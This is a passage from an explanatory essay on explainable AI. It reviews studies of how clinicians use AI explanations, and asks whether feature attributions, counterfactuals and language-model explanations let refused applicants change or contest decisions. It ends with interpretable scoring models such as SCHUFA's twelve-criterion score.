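When participants saw the AI's answer also seemed to matter. Xu and colleagues had half of them make their own diagnosis before seeing it, while the other half saw it first. Among doctors with written explanations, seeing the answer first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were correct only when the AI was. If the same is true on a ward, a nurse should look at the patient before reading the software's explanation for flagging him.

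### Clinicians who did better and worse

An average can hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric doctor estimated the age of the pregnancy in each of 65 ultrasound images. They did this first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the scan with scans the AI had learned from.

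Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimate, and to 14.3 with explanations. The last improvement could well be chance. It could also be practice, since everyone did the three stages in the same order. The AI by itself was off by only 9.4 days on average, so the clinicians would have done better still by copying its answers. (They normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye, so this was an unfamiliar task.)

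Some of the clinicians did worse with explanations than without. One of them went from agreeing with the AI on 49% of images to 98%, while another went from 97% to 69%. Nicolson and colleagues looked for factors that predicted who benefited, such as age, experience or attitudes to AI, but found none that they could have known in advance. With ten people, they could have detected only a very strong pattern.

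Clinicians who called the explanations helpful afterwards tended to be those whose estimates had improved. A hospital could perhaps let staff switch off explanations they don't find useful, though basing a policy on evidence from ten people would be risky.

The study also has a good measure of whether clinicians know when to override a score, a skill they need. Nicolson and colleagues counted a clinician's reliance as appropriate if she followed the AI when its estimate was better than her own, or kept her own estimate when the AI's was worse. Reliance was appropriate 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. With explanations, clinicians' confidence in their answers rose slightly, but their trust in the AI did not.

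### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

Supporters of explanations often argue that a doctor who sees bad advice can check the reasons and reject it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested whether doctors look at the reasons. Nineteen intensive care doctors examined a mannequin in a simulated ward and read its charts. A nurse then asked them what doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug to give. They answered, saw an AI's recommendation on a large screen, and could then change their answers.

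Some of the recommendations were deliberately dangerous. Each one appeared beside four explanations, including one that showed which features mattered most. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked.

The doctors noticed the unsafe advice. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. But almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. They rested on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. That gap could be chance, though Nagendran and colleagues say they had too few doctors to rule out a real difference.

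A bigger limitation of the experiment as a test of explanations is that each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Even a doctor who studied them closely would have found no sign that the advice was unsafe, so it was reasonable to ignore them. Most real attributions have a milder version of this problem, because a model can reach a bad score from sensible-looking factors.

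Doctors gave the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their rating of each one was unrelated to how much they looked at it. In earlier work, Nagendran and colleagues found that such ratings were a poor guide to what doctors prescribed. Nagendran's and Nicolson's groups measured different things, so their results may be compatible despite seeming to conflict. A doctor can also glance at a chart and still be right that it helped.

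### The average effect on decisions

So far, these explanations seem to have small effects on whether people decide correctly, and a recent meta-analysis found similar results. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between options and the researchers knew the right answer. Haag measured effects as the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the spread of individual scores.

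People given an AI's answer and an explanation did better than people with no help by 0.52 on this scale. They did better than people given the AI's answer alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores typically varied by 15 percentage points, the gain would be about 8 points over no help and a little over 1 point over the answer alone.

Even the small effect may be an overestimate. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in the experiments with the highest risk of bias, for instance because of how researchers assigned people to groups. In those with a low risk, it was 0.05, which could be chance. When Haag left out the high-risk experiments, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant.

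Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. The differences between the three types could be due to chance, so they don't establish that attributions work better. These averages are still a reason to be cautious about the promising result for counterfactuals in the loan experiment.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reports much more favourable results. In this review, 23 of 34 studies found better diagnostic performance with explanations, and 24 of 33 assessments found more trust or confidence. But many of these studies compared doctors before and after they got AI help. In one example, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, so some or all of the gain may have come from the AI's answer. Haag's two comparisons show that explanations that look impressive against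 no help at all can look nearly useless against an AI that just gives its answer.

More explanation doesn't reliably help. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) showed 28 clinicians breast ultrasound images with an AI's suggested diagnosis, then added in turn probabilities, the tumour's location and the AI's confidence in that location. Neither the clinicians' trust nor their accuracy improved consistently as the information increased.

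### From images to sentences about conditions

The skin, pregnancy and breast experiments all used images, so their results apply only partly to a sentence attributing risk to heart failure. Someone who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the mole, whereas a doctor who reads that heart failure accounts for 57% of a patient's excess risk can confirm the heart failure but can't see whether 57% is a sensible figure. In this respect, readers of attributions are probably worse placed to catch a model's mistakes than people looking at photographs.

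The written explanations in the skin experiment also differed from feature attributions. The language model received the AI's diagnosis and justified it in confident prose, which is closer to arguing for the diagnosis than to reporting how it was calculated. A one-line attribution from a fixed template should be less persuasive. But hospitals and lenders that use a language model to turn SHAP values into a story come much closer to what Xu and colleagues tested, and the story may also misstate whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

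The blood, cancer, loan and intensive care experiments are more relevant because people worked mainly from recorded facts. They suggest that readers can pick out the top factor and that clinical wording makes advice more acceptable. They give little reason to think that readers understand the percentages or can use them to catch errors. In another experiment, cited by Rago and colleagues, intensive care doctors made prescribing decisions from written cases, and a feature attribution had no benefit over the prediction alone.

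### When explanations helped

Still, some experiments have found benefits. Rezaeian and colleagues cite a sales-prediction experiment in which SHAP explanations improved people's decisions and made them follow the AI more, though participants did not report trusting it more. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, found that explanations modelled on dermatologists' reasoning improved diagnosis. An earlier study of this approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that dermatologists trusted the system more and felt more confident when it pointed to parts of the image and described them in text.

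A dermatologist can check such an explanation in seconds because she knows what the described features look like and the explanation shows her where they are. Expertise also seems to help people use feature attributions. Cau and Spano describe an experiment on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. When people knew something about the subject, lists of feature contributions did relatively well at helping them understand the model and judge when to trust it.

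Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a different kind of benefit in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole under three conditions: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a display of how biased the AI might be between ethnic groups. To keep the cases fair, they gave invented men and women of different races the same criminal histories.

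With the bias display, people's decisions were less biased by both sex and ethnicity than when they worked alone. Their decisions were also slightly fairer than with the recommendation alone, and they performed better at the task. The display gave them information they couldn't have worked out from one prisoner's file, whereas an attribution mostly repeats facts from the file with weights attached.

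It isn't clear that the information itself made the difference. Daish and colleagues used a random number generator to produce the bias figures, which therefore didn't describe a real model. The display covered only ethnic bias, yet people's decisions were also less biased by sex than when they worked alone. Perhaps seeing the word "bias" reminded people to be careful, and a plain warning might have worked just as well. The AI's recommendations, which Daish and colleagues had deliberately balanced, probably helped too.

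Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than what type of explanation it is. People sorting cases quickly often have little use for reasons, but counterfactuals can help people explore what would change an outcome. This is plausible, though Haag's data can't confirm it because few of the experiments measured that fit.

The evidence that explanations help is more convincing when readers could compare them with something they already knew or could see. The heart failure sentence is therefore most likely to help an experienced doctor who knows the patient. She can at least ask whether his heart failure should be the main reason for concern, like the nurse who discounts a patient's long-standing use of oxygen. A patient reading the same sentence at home usually can't do this, so he is more like the lay people who followed the AI's written explanations whether they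 were right or wrong.

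## Can a person use the explanation to change or contest the decision?

A refused applicant who misreads the percentages can still find them useful if they show her something she can do. She might seek recourse by changing her circumstances and applying again, or contest the refusal as a mistake. For recourse she needs facts she can change, but the facts that would help her contest a refusal are often ones she can't change or shouldn't have to, such as her age or an error in her file.

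### Reasons without recourse

SHAP ranks features by how much they contributed to a score, whether or not anyone can change them. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with invented data on two features: whether an applicant is 60 or older, and whether she has at least $60,000 in savings. Applicants under 60 with those savings are the only group in which most people repay. The most accurate model therefore approves only that group, a quarter of all applicants.

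Suppose a 65-year-old woman with low savings applies for a loan and is refused. When she is compared with everyone in the data, the Shapley formula attributes half of the refusal to her age and half to her savings. The explanation "Low savings account for 50% of the refusal" would be correct, but she would not get the loan however long she saved.

Sometimes a person can change a feature, but no change to it would help. Cheon and colleagues trained a model on a public credit dataset and looked at one refused applicant's four largest SHAP contributions. These included age, which nobody can change, and the share of available credit in use, which the applicant could not have changed enough to be approved. Changes to two other features, income and whether the applicant had several credit lines, could have reversed the decision, but neither feature was among the top four.

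### Scoring features by whether changing them works

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by a *responsiveness score* instead. For a feature *j*, it is

μⱼ = (allowed changes to *j* that lead to approval) ÷ (all allowed changes to *j*)

Someone first has to write down which changes are allowed. An applicant can't choose to change her age, for example, and if she adds two years of account history, she also gets two years older. Software then lists every combination of feature values she could reach by changing one feature, or takes a random sample if there are too many, and runs each one through the model. This works for any model because it uses only the model's outputs.

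In one worked example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. She could cut her loans to two, one or none. The model approves her with two or none but, oddly, not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always gets her approved, so that scores 1, while her age scores 0.

Cheon and colleagues tested standard attributions on three public lending datasets. For each refused applicant, they took the four features with the largest SHAP values. Four is the most reasons that the comments on Regulation B encourage lenders to give. The middle column below shows how often the applicant could have gained approval by changing only one of those four features.

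| Dataset and model | Refused applicants who could succeed by changing one feature | SHAP's four reasons included such a feature | Same, after dropping features nobody can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit, logistic regression | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Home-equity credit, boosted trees | 25.3% | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 68.2% | 0.9% | 32.7% |
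| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 76.0% | 56.7% | 69.4% |

SHAP does not account for all of these failures. In the first row, 36.8% of refused applicants could succeed only by changing two or more features together, and 22.2% could not succeed at all, so no list of separate reasons would have been enough for them. SHAP accounts for more of the failure in the German data, where about seven in ten refused applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature, but SHAP's reasons almost never included it. LIME did little better there. Its reasons included such a feature 8.3% of the time with logistic regression and never with boosted trees.

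Applicants' real position is probably worse than the first column suggests, because Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone. Someone caring for a sick parent, for example, may not be able to raise her income even if the dataset allows that change.

Even when changing the feature named in a reason could lead to approval, the reason may not show which way to change it or by how much. One applicant was using 99% of the available credit. The model would have approved that person at 66%, but not at 55%, and again below about 50%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get approval only by earning at least 581 less. The researchers found that fewer than 7% of explanations from SHAP or LIME included even one feature that would lead to approval at every value past some threshold in the direction most people would expect.

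A lender could fix part of this by listing the most responsive features. But the score is flawed as advice because it treats paying off one loan and paying off all three as equally easy, though Cheon and colleagues describe a version that accounts for how hard each change is. They also suggest withholding explanations from people who have no recourse and alerting developers or regulators instead, but Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons whether or not the applicant can act on them. The woman of 65 has a strong interest in knowing that her age counted against her because she can't change it. It would be better to give her the principal reasons and say separately which changes, if any, would help.

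An "even if" sentence can warn a person that a particular change would not alter the decision. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses someone a $70,000 loan and adds that it would still have refused $10,000. The customer learns that asking for less would not help. The paper's method also names another factor that keeps the result the same, such as a poor credit score. People in the user studies preferred this longer version, but their preference doesn't show that it made them better able to change or contest a decision.

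### A family refused twice

A reason can be true, important and within a person's power to change, and still be bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for US public housing. Its net assets are above the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home suitable to live in. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough to bar the family. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, explains the refusal by citing the asset limit and the correct regulation. The family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, and the agency refuses it again because of the home.

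To say when this happens, we can define a *reason* as a set of facts that forces a refusal whatever the other facts are, with none that could be left out. There are two reasons for refusing the family, each a single fact. A reason can also contain several facts. Under the food assistance rules, one reason is that the applicant is at least a half-time student *and* meets none of the exemptions for students. Changing either fact removes that reason.

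Let *C* be the facts that an explanation cites and the person could change without asking for something different. Acting on the explanation can succeed only if

*C* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅ for every reason *R*

which means that the cited facts must include at least one fact from each reason. If they miss a reason completely, that reason stays in place and forces another refusal. If they touch every reason, the facts left unchanged are no longer enough to force a refusal, so some change to the cited facts must work. One fact can be enough when all the reasons share it. The housing family's reasons share nothing, so the explanation has to mention both the assets and the home.

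Arunkumar V applied this test to simplified versions of seven rule systems. Three decide eligibility for US benefits (food assistance, student aid and public housing), and the other four control access to documents or software. In six of the seven, no single reason was enough in 95% to 100% of the refusals that had at least two reasons. The exception was a set of access rules for the code-sharing site GitHub, where all the reasons involved the person's role.

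In the benefit systems, 2,176 of 3,108 possible refusals for food assistance and 2,204 of 2,292 for public housing had several reasons. These figures count every combination of facts once, however rare it is in real life, so they don't measure how many actual applicants are refused for several reasons. When Arunkumar V held fixed the facts that people can't reasonably change, such as citizenship, between 45% and 86% of the benefit refusals with several reasons had no recourse, so there was nothing to advise the applicant to change.

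### What 20 language models told people

Arunkumar V then gave 20 language models the rules, the request and the decision, and asked them to explain refusals. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would have led to approval. For refusals with several reasons, pass rates ranged from 23% for Gemma-3-12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Pass rates fell as the number of independent reasons rose.

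| Independent reasons | 11 small open models | 4 open models using extended reasoning | 5 models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

Checking whether an explanation was correct did not help catch these failures. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, citing a true reason scored 0.49 as a predictor of whether an explanation would pass. Language models acting as judges also missed the failures when asked whether the reasons were true, and gave high marks to 84% to 89% of the explanations. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge scored 0.97. An agency that audits its letters should therefore ask whether acting on the explanation would work.

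The test was also easy to pass, because an explanation didn't have to say which change to make. Arunkumar V asked three of the weaker models to tell people exactly what to change, then made those changes and reran the decision. The advice worked only 17% to 21% of the time.

Most of the remedies are simple. Adding one sentence to the prompt that asks for every rule that caused the refusal raised the pass rates of the 14 weakest models by 14 to 61 percentage points. An agency that runs the rules in software can do better by calculating all the reasons and giving the model the list. When Arunkumar V did this with three small models, their pass rates averaged 95%.

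This study involved no human readers, and some studies with people are more encouraging. Arunkumar V cites user studies in which, when only one reason applied, ordinary reason codes helped people get a different decision as often as counterfactual explanations did.

### How scores differ from rules

The housing problem doesn't carry over directly to a credit score or a hospital risk score, because in most scoring models strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another, while under the housing rules a very low income can't make up for owning a home.

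The lender in the earlier points example refused an applicant who had 35 points and needed 60. The missing 25 points can come from any of the three factors. Suppose an applicant can earn at most 40 points for debts, and she has 20. Clearing every debt would take her to 55, and the lender would still refuse her. If a longer stay at her address then earned her another 5, she would pass. Her debts were a good reason for the refusal, but she couldn't have known from a percentage that paying them off would leave her short.

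So with scores, people are more likely to fail because they changed too little than because a second bar also applied. Many decisions combine scores and bars, however. If a lender scores its applicants and also refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, an applicant with a low score and a bankruptcy has two independent reasons for refusal, like the family. A notice with four reasons could follow the comments on Regulation B and still be useless to someone with five such bars, who could fix all four and still be refused.

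### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation, such as "with $5,000 more income, you would have got the loan", shows how large a change would have led to a different decision. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) distinguishes counterfactuals, which explain a decision, from measures of feature importance, which explain a predicted score.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the idea popular in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, so that it describes the closest possible world in which the result is different. Software usually looks for the altered applicant *x′* who passes, *f(x′)* ≥ *t*, with the smallest value of

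*d(x, x′)* = Σ |*x*ⱼ − *x′*ⱼ| ÷ *s*ⱼ

Here *s*ⱼ is a typical spread for feature *j* in the lender's data. Dividing by it puts dollars and years on a common scale.

That scale has little to do with the applicant's life. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine two lenders, one whose data make a year in the job equivalent to $5,000 of income and another whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. Suppose an applicant could pass at either lender with $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. Without asking which is easier for her, the first lender would treat the raise as the larger change (1.6 years) and tell her to wait, while the second would treat it as the smaller one (0.8 years) and tell her to earn more.

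Barocas and colleagues also show why "earn $5,000 more" doesn't tell a loan applicant how to act. She could find a better-paid job, but that would reset her length of employment, which the model also uses, and the lender might refuse her again. If she stayed in her job and waited for a raise, she would need less than $5,000 more, because her length of employment would grow too. If the lender never told her that length of employment mattered, she has no reason to avoid changing jobs.

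*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) argues that counterfactuals show people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. It proposes recommending actions instead, using a causal model to work out the knock-on effects of each one. This is a better goal, but the causal model has to be right, and the effect of a new job on savings or debt varies a lot between people.

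Another assumption is that the model makes approval steadily more likely as a feature improves. If it doesn't, an applicant who falls just short of her target, or overshoots it, may end up worse off than before. The explanation can also hide a choice of outcome, since a lender sets an interest rate as well as approving or rejecting the application. The change that would get an applicant an expensive loan may be quite different from the one that would get her a cheaper loan. She may not realise that the lender has chosen which change to describe, and that it could choose the one leading to the more profitable loan.

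Advice that suits one applicant may be foolish for another. Someone who needs better health insurance shouldn't stay in her job just to build up her length of employment. A lender could tailor its advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but she may not want to share that information. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. Offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and her co-authors suggested, seems a sensible way to avoid it, since she can choose one without telling the lender why.

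### When the advice expires

Most recourse takes months or years, and lenders retrain their models. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), existing methods tend to assume that the model and the world stay the same and that only the applicant's own actions make a difference. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that trends over time can invalidate recommendations, even those designed to be robust, and that using past data to anticipate the trends helps somewhat. Switching models can also invalidate recommendations, even if no time has passed. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) cites earlier work in which counterfactuals for one model didn't always work for another that was equally good.

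The advice can also stop working if many people follow it. In an example from *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, a university's admissions model counts the books an applicant's family owns. An applicant could buy 1,000 books and improve her chances without learning anything. If the university recommended this to everyone, book ownership would stop predicting academic ability, and a retrained model would give it little weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) studies whether people who follow the advice still get the result they wanted once the model has adapted to them.

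Acting on a feature attribution can be especially dangerous for patients. If a prescription for diuretics raises a man's predicted risk of readmission, he could lower his score by stopping the tablets, but he would probably get sicker.

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and her co-authors wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. If an applicant made the change it described, the lender would have to approve her, even if it had since updated its model. This would make counterfactuals much more valuable to applicants. It would also require lenders to make some loans that they now had good reason to think were bad, so they would probably want the promise to expire after a few months.

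### Why an explanation rarely proves a mistake

All of this assumes that the applicant accepts the refusal. If she thinks it was wrong, telling her to earn more doesn't help her challenge it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanations give her very little she can use to contest the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues judge lenders by the lenders' own aims. A refusal is wrong in the fullest sense if the applicant would have repaid. It is wrong in a weaker sense if her true facts put her chance of repaying above the threshold the lender chose. They prove that, for three kinds of explanation, a clash between the explanation and common sense shows at most that the model is wrong *somewhere* near her case, although people usually hope such a clash will reveal one of these two errors.

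Suppose a rejected loan applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan with $100 more income. She objects that $100 shouldn't matter. If she is right, the lender should give the same answer to her application and to one with $100 more income, but that could mean refusing both.

The same thing happens with LIME, which fits a straight line to the model's scores for slightly altered versions of the applicant. The line might slope the wrong way, so that asking for a larger loan seems to improve her chances. The model must then be wrong about some of those altered applicants, though it could still be right about her. The Anchors method gives a condition under which the model nearly always makes the same decision for similar people. If she believes her high salary should be enough for approval, and an anchor implies refusal for many people with the same salary,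 the model is wrong about some of them.

These conclusions also depend on her common sense being right. A lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, even if they are otherwise alike. Since nearly every model makes errors somewhere, finding one in a case similar to hers is a weak argument for reversing her own refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues don't analyze SHAP fully, but they doubt that one Shapley-based method would support even these conclusions, because it relies heavily on the model's output for people very unlike the applicant.

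The proofs are convincing for the cases they cover. They deliberately leave out discrimination, where an attribution is most likely to help. For example, the applicant whose age of 55 contributed 40% to a rejection could contest it without showing that the model predicts badly.

### Three stronger kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people other evidence. One kind is disagreement between models that are equally good. The equally accurate models in an earlier section gave different reasons for the same decision, but such models can also reach different decisions. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices that it had no strong reason to make one way or the other, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse her. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. Either way, a model picked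 at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

Pr(wrong) ≥ min(share approving, share refusing)

This is useful to know, but it seems a better argument for reviewing the decision than for reversing it. The lender could fairly reply that most of its models led to a refusal. The models will also give some conflicting results for anyone close to the cutoff, and lenders can't approve all of those applicants.

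A person has a much stronger case for contesting a decision when the input data are wrong. A woman whose file still lists a debt she paid off years ago needs to see the data the lender used and find out what the model would have decided with the correct data. If it would have approved her, the lender can reject her complaint only by doubting its own model. An attribution might have led her to the error if the debt was among the few reasons listed, but a copy of her file would show it either way.

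The last kind of evidence is a fact that was not among the model's inputs. A student flagged by cheating-detection software can produce early drafts and a version history. A loan applicant with an old default can show three years of steady pay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more facts makes no more mistakes on average than one with fewer, which supports taking such evidence seriously. In practice the lender has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters enough to change the decision. This is slow, and probably easier for people who are good at arguing.

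Freiesleben and colleagues think Europeans arguably have rights to all this already, because under the GDPR people can put their point of view and companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. That reading is most natural for the data and for extra facts, but it is a stretch to get from minimising errors to a duty to train dozens of spare models and report their outputs. The researchers accept that their proposals would be costly and might expose trade secrets, but reply that if a company can't support people who contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions.

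### What counterfactuals do let people contest

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more hopeful, partly because they set a lower standard. They distinguish evidence that is enough to *overturn* a decision from evidence that is enough to *trigger* a review, and they require only the second. By that standard, an explanation is sufficient if it suggests a serious possibility of error, even if it doesn't prove there was one.

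Discrimination is their best case. They discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. The explanation "With a better test result, you would have had an interview" establishes that the test made the difference. He would still have to show that his condition affected his answers and had little bearing on the work, and he had past job reports to help with that. The explanation "If you were white, you would have had an interview" might be enough on its own to show discrimination.

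Software that looks for the smallest or most practical change probably wouldn't produce that last sentence. Counterfactuals for recourse should avoid race, age and sex because people can't change them, but someone looking for discrimination needs counterfactuals that change those traits. A full check also has to cover combinations of traits, because a model might favour white men without favouring white applicants or men in general. The number of checks therefore grows quickly, from three for two traits to 31 for five.

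This kind of check also fails when the model doesn't use the trait as an input. For the lender whose model used time at address as a stand-in for ethnicity, changing an applicant's ethnicity would not change the decision, so the counterfactual would wrongly reassure her.

Counterfactuals can also show people that a pattern doesn't fit them. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that he would not have received this rating if he ate meat. That makes sense for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him that the rating depends on his diet, and he responds with information the model lacks, that he has thalassemia. His condition is the kind of neglected evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues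 recommend, and the explanation helped him identify it. An attribution that put most of the risk down to his diet could have helped him in much the same way, though he would have needed to know a fair amount about iron with either explanation.

The two papers agree about plain errors in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it happened to name that ratio and a figure she already met. Huang and Grote think the bank should show her the record and ask whether it is right.

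Huang and Grote would also let people test a limited number of their own what-if questions on the model, so that the company can't pick only the counterfactuals that suit it. The number is limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. But a person with ten questions has to know what to ask, and Behm might never have thought to ask about the personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers who know the law and the model and can help people choose. Case workers would be expensive, and a company seems unlikely to pay for one in a dispute over a €10 phone contract.

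## What could be given instead of, or along with, an attribution?

Critics of feature attributions have proposed other things to give a refused applicant, a nurse or a bank examiner. The table compares four of them.

| Proposal | What it adds | Main cost | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an interpretable model | The effect of any change in the facts | Possibly some accuracy, and the model's secrecy | Affected people, practitioners and model checkers |
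| Attach an explanation card | The limits within which an explanation holds | Extra analysis, and more to read | Applicants or specialists, depending on the card |
| Justify the decision | Why the lender thinks it was right to use these facts | Staff time, and the risk of a good story that isn't the real reason | Affected people and courts |
| Show how well the model performs | How often the score is right, and for whom | Many cases with known outcomes | Practitioners, model checkers and supervisors |

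### Models that people can read

If a model is simple enough, its calculation can serve as the explanation. The invented readmission model from earlier fits in a points table:

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Any patient | 5 |
| Heart failure | 10 |
| Kidney disease | 5 |
| Both conditions | 20 more |

A doctor with this table can see that a patient with both conditions scores 40 and would score 10 without heart failure. She couldn't get the second number from "57% of the excess risk".

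Without its last row, the table would be an additive model, in which each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are:

score = *b* + *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here *b* is a starting score, and each *g* turns one feature into points, using a single weight, a curve or a set of steps. Additive models are easy to read but leave out joint effects. If the four kinds of patient were equally common, the best-fitting additive table would start at 0 and give 20 points for heart failure and 15 for kidney disease. The patient with both would score 35 instead of 40, and the other three scores would also be wrong by 5 points. Adding a row for patients with both conditions fixes this. But a model with 31 measures has 465 possible pairs, so a developer has to pick the few that matter most.

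Günther and colleagues explain that a feature's SHAP value in an additive model depends only on that feature. An attribution then means roughly what most readers assume. The full table is still more useful, because it also shows the reader the rows that don't apply to her yet.

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of an unreadable model can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the original. She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the inputs are recorded facts with a clear meaning. For example, a few rules about age and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used for US defendants. Rudin suggests banning unreadable models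 from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder alternative she offers is to require anyone who introduces an unreadable model to report how accurate readable ones were.

Her first argument seems too strong, since an explanation can be incomplete and still true. The 57%, for example, was a correct answer to a question about dividing up the excess. Her second argument is more convincing. If a readable model is just as accurate, a lender or hospital has little excuse for using anything else.

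Some evidence from medicine supports her. Caruana and colleagues, who described the asthma rule, compared several models on hospital records. At predicting deaths from pneumonia, an additive model with some two-feature terms scored 0.858 (where 0.5 is chance), slightly above two methods that are much harder to read (0.849 and 0.846). At predicting readmission within 30 days, it scored 0.783, against 0.784 for the better of those two. Logistic regression scored lower on readmission, at 0.752. These results date from 2015, and newer methods may have widened the gap.

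The evidence from credit is thinner. The constrained neural network that Nair and colleagues tested did slightly better than an unconstrained one, but only on simulated data, and neither model could be printed as a table. Górski cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough, and adds that this matches his own experience. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much accuracy those banks gave up.

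### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, is now trying out a readable score on a national scale. It holds data on more than 68 million people. On 17 March 2026 it launched a score that uses twelve criteria in place of about 250 data points, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score of its kind. Each criterion adds points to a total that runs from 100 to 999.

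For example, SCHUFA gives 117 points to someone with no inquiries or new contracts for current accounts or credit cards in the past twelve months. One inquiry or contract earns 82 points, two earn 44, and three or more earn nothing. Several within 28 days count as one. Time at the current address earns nothing for the first seven months, then 6 points, rising to 63 in the tenth year and 94 after twenty years.

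Suppose a woman has lived in her flat for twelve years and applied for one credit card this year. If she moves, she loses 63 points. If she applies for another card two months after the first, she loses 38 more. She can add up these losses before she signs a lease, which she couldn't do with any list of percentages.

Huertas reports that the table gives 264 points to people with no payment problems on file and 100 to people who have just settled one. Someone with an unsettled problem gets no score, so points elsewhere in the table cannot make up for it.

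SCHUFA expected 83% of people to stay in the same score class under its new score, 9% to move up and 8% to move down. Some of those who lost out complained to consumer advice centres, and the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected their cases in *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026). The cases show what people still want to know when the score's calculation is public, but not how common the complaints are, because vzbv chose striking cases from March to May.

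One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, yet scored only 695. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* points out that the calculation uses past contract information and does not assess a person's financial situation, which helps explain his score. He could follow every step of the calculation and still object to what it measures.

Another person asked what his flat had to do with his finances. SCHUFA answers that, statistically, people who have recently moved are more likely to get into payment difficulties, which is a correlation rather than the reason he was asking for. In a set of lecture slides, Blasek (2025) welcomes the extra clarity but asks whether "our statistics say so" just leads from one black box into the next.

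Readable points can also hide a proxy for a trait such as age. SCHUFA says its criteria do not include age, origin, sex or name, Biallo reports. But it gives the full 69 points for a person's oldest bank contract only if the contract is at least 20 years old, which is out of reach for a 22-year-old. One 22-year-old complained to an advice centre that the score treats ordinary facts of being young as risks.

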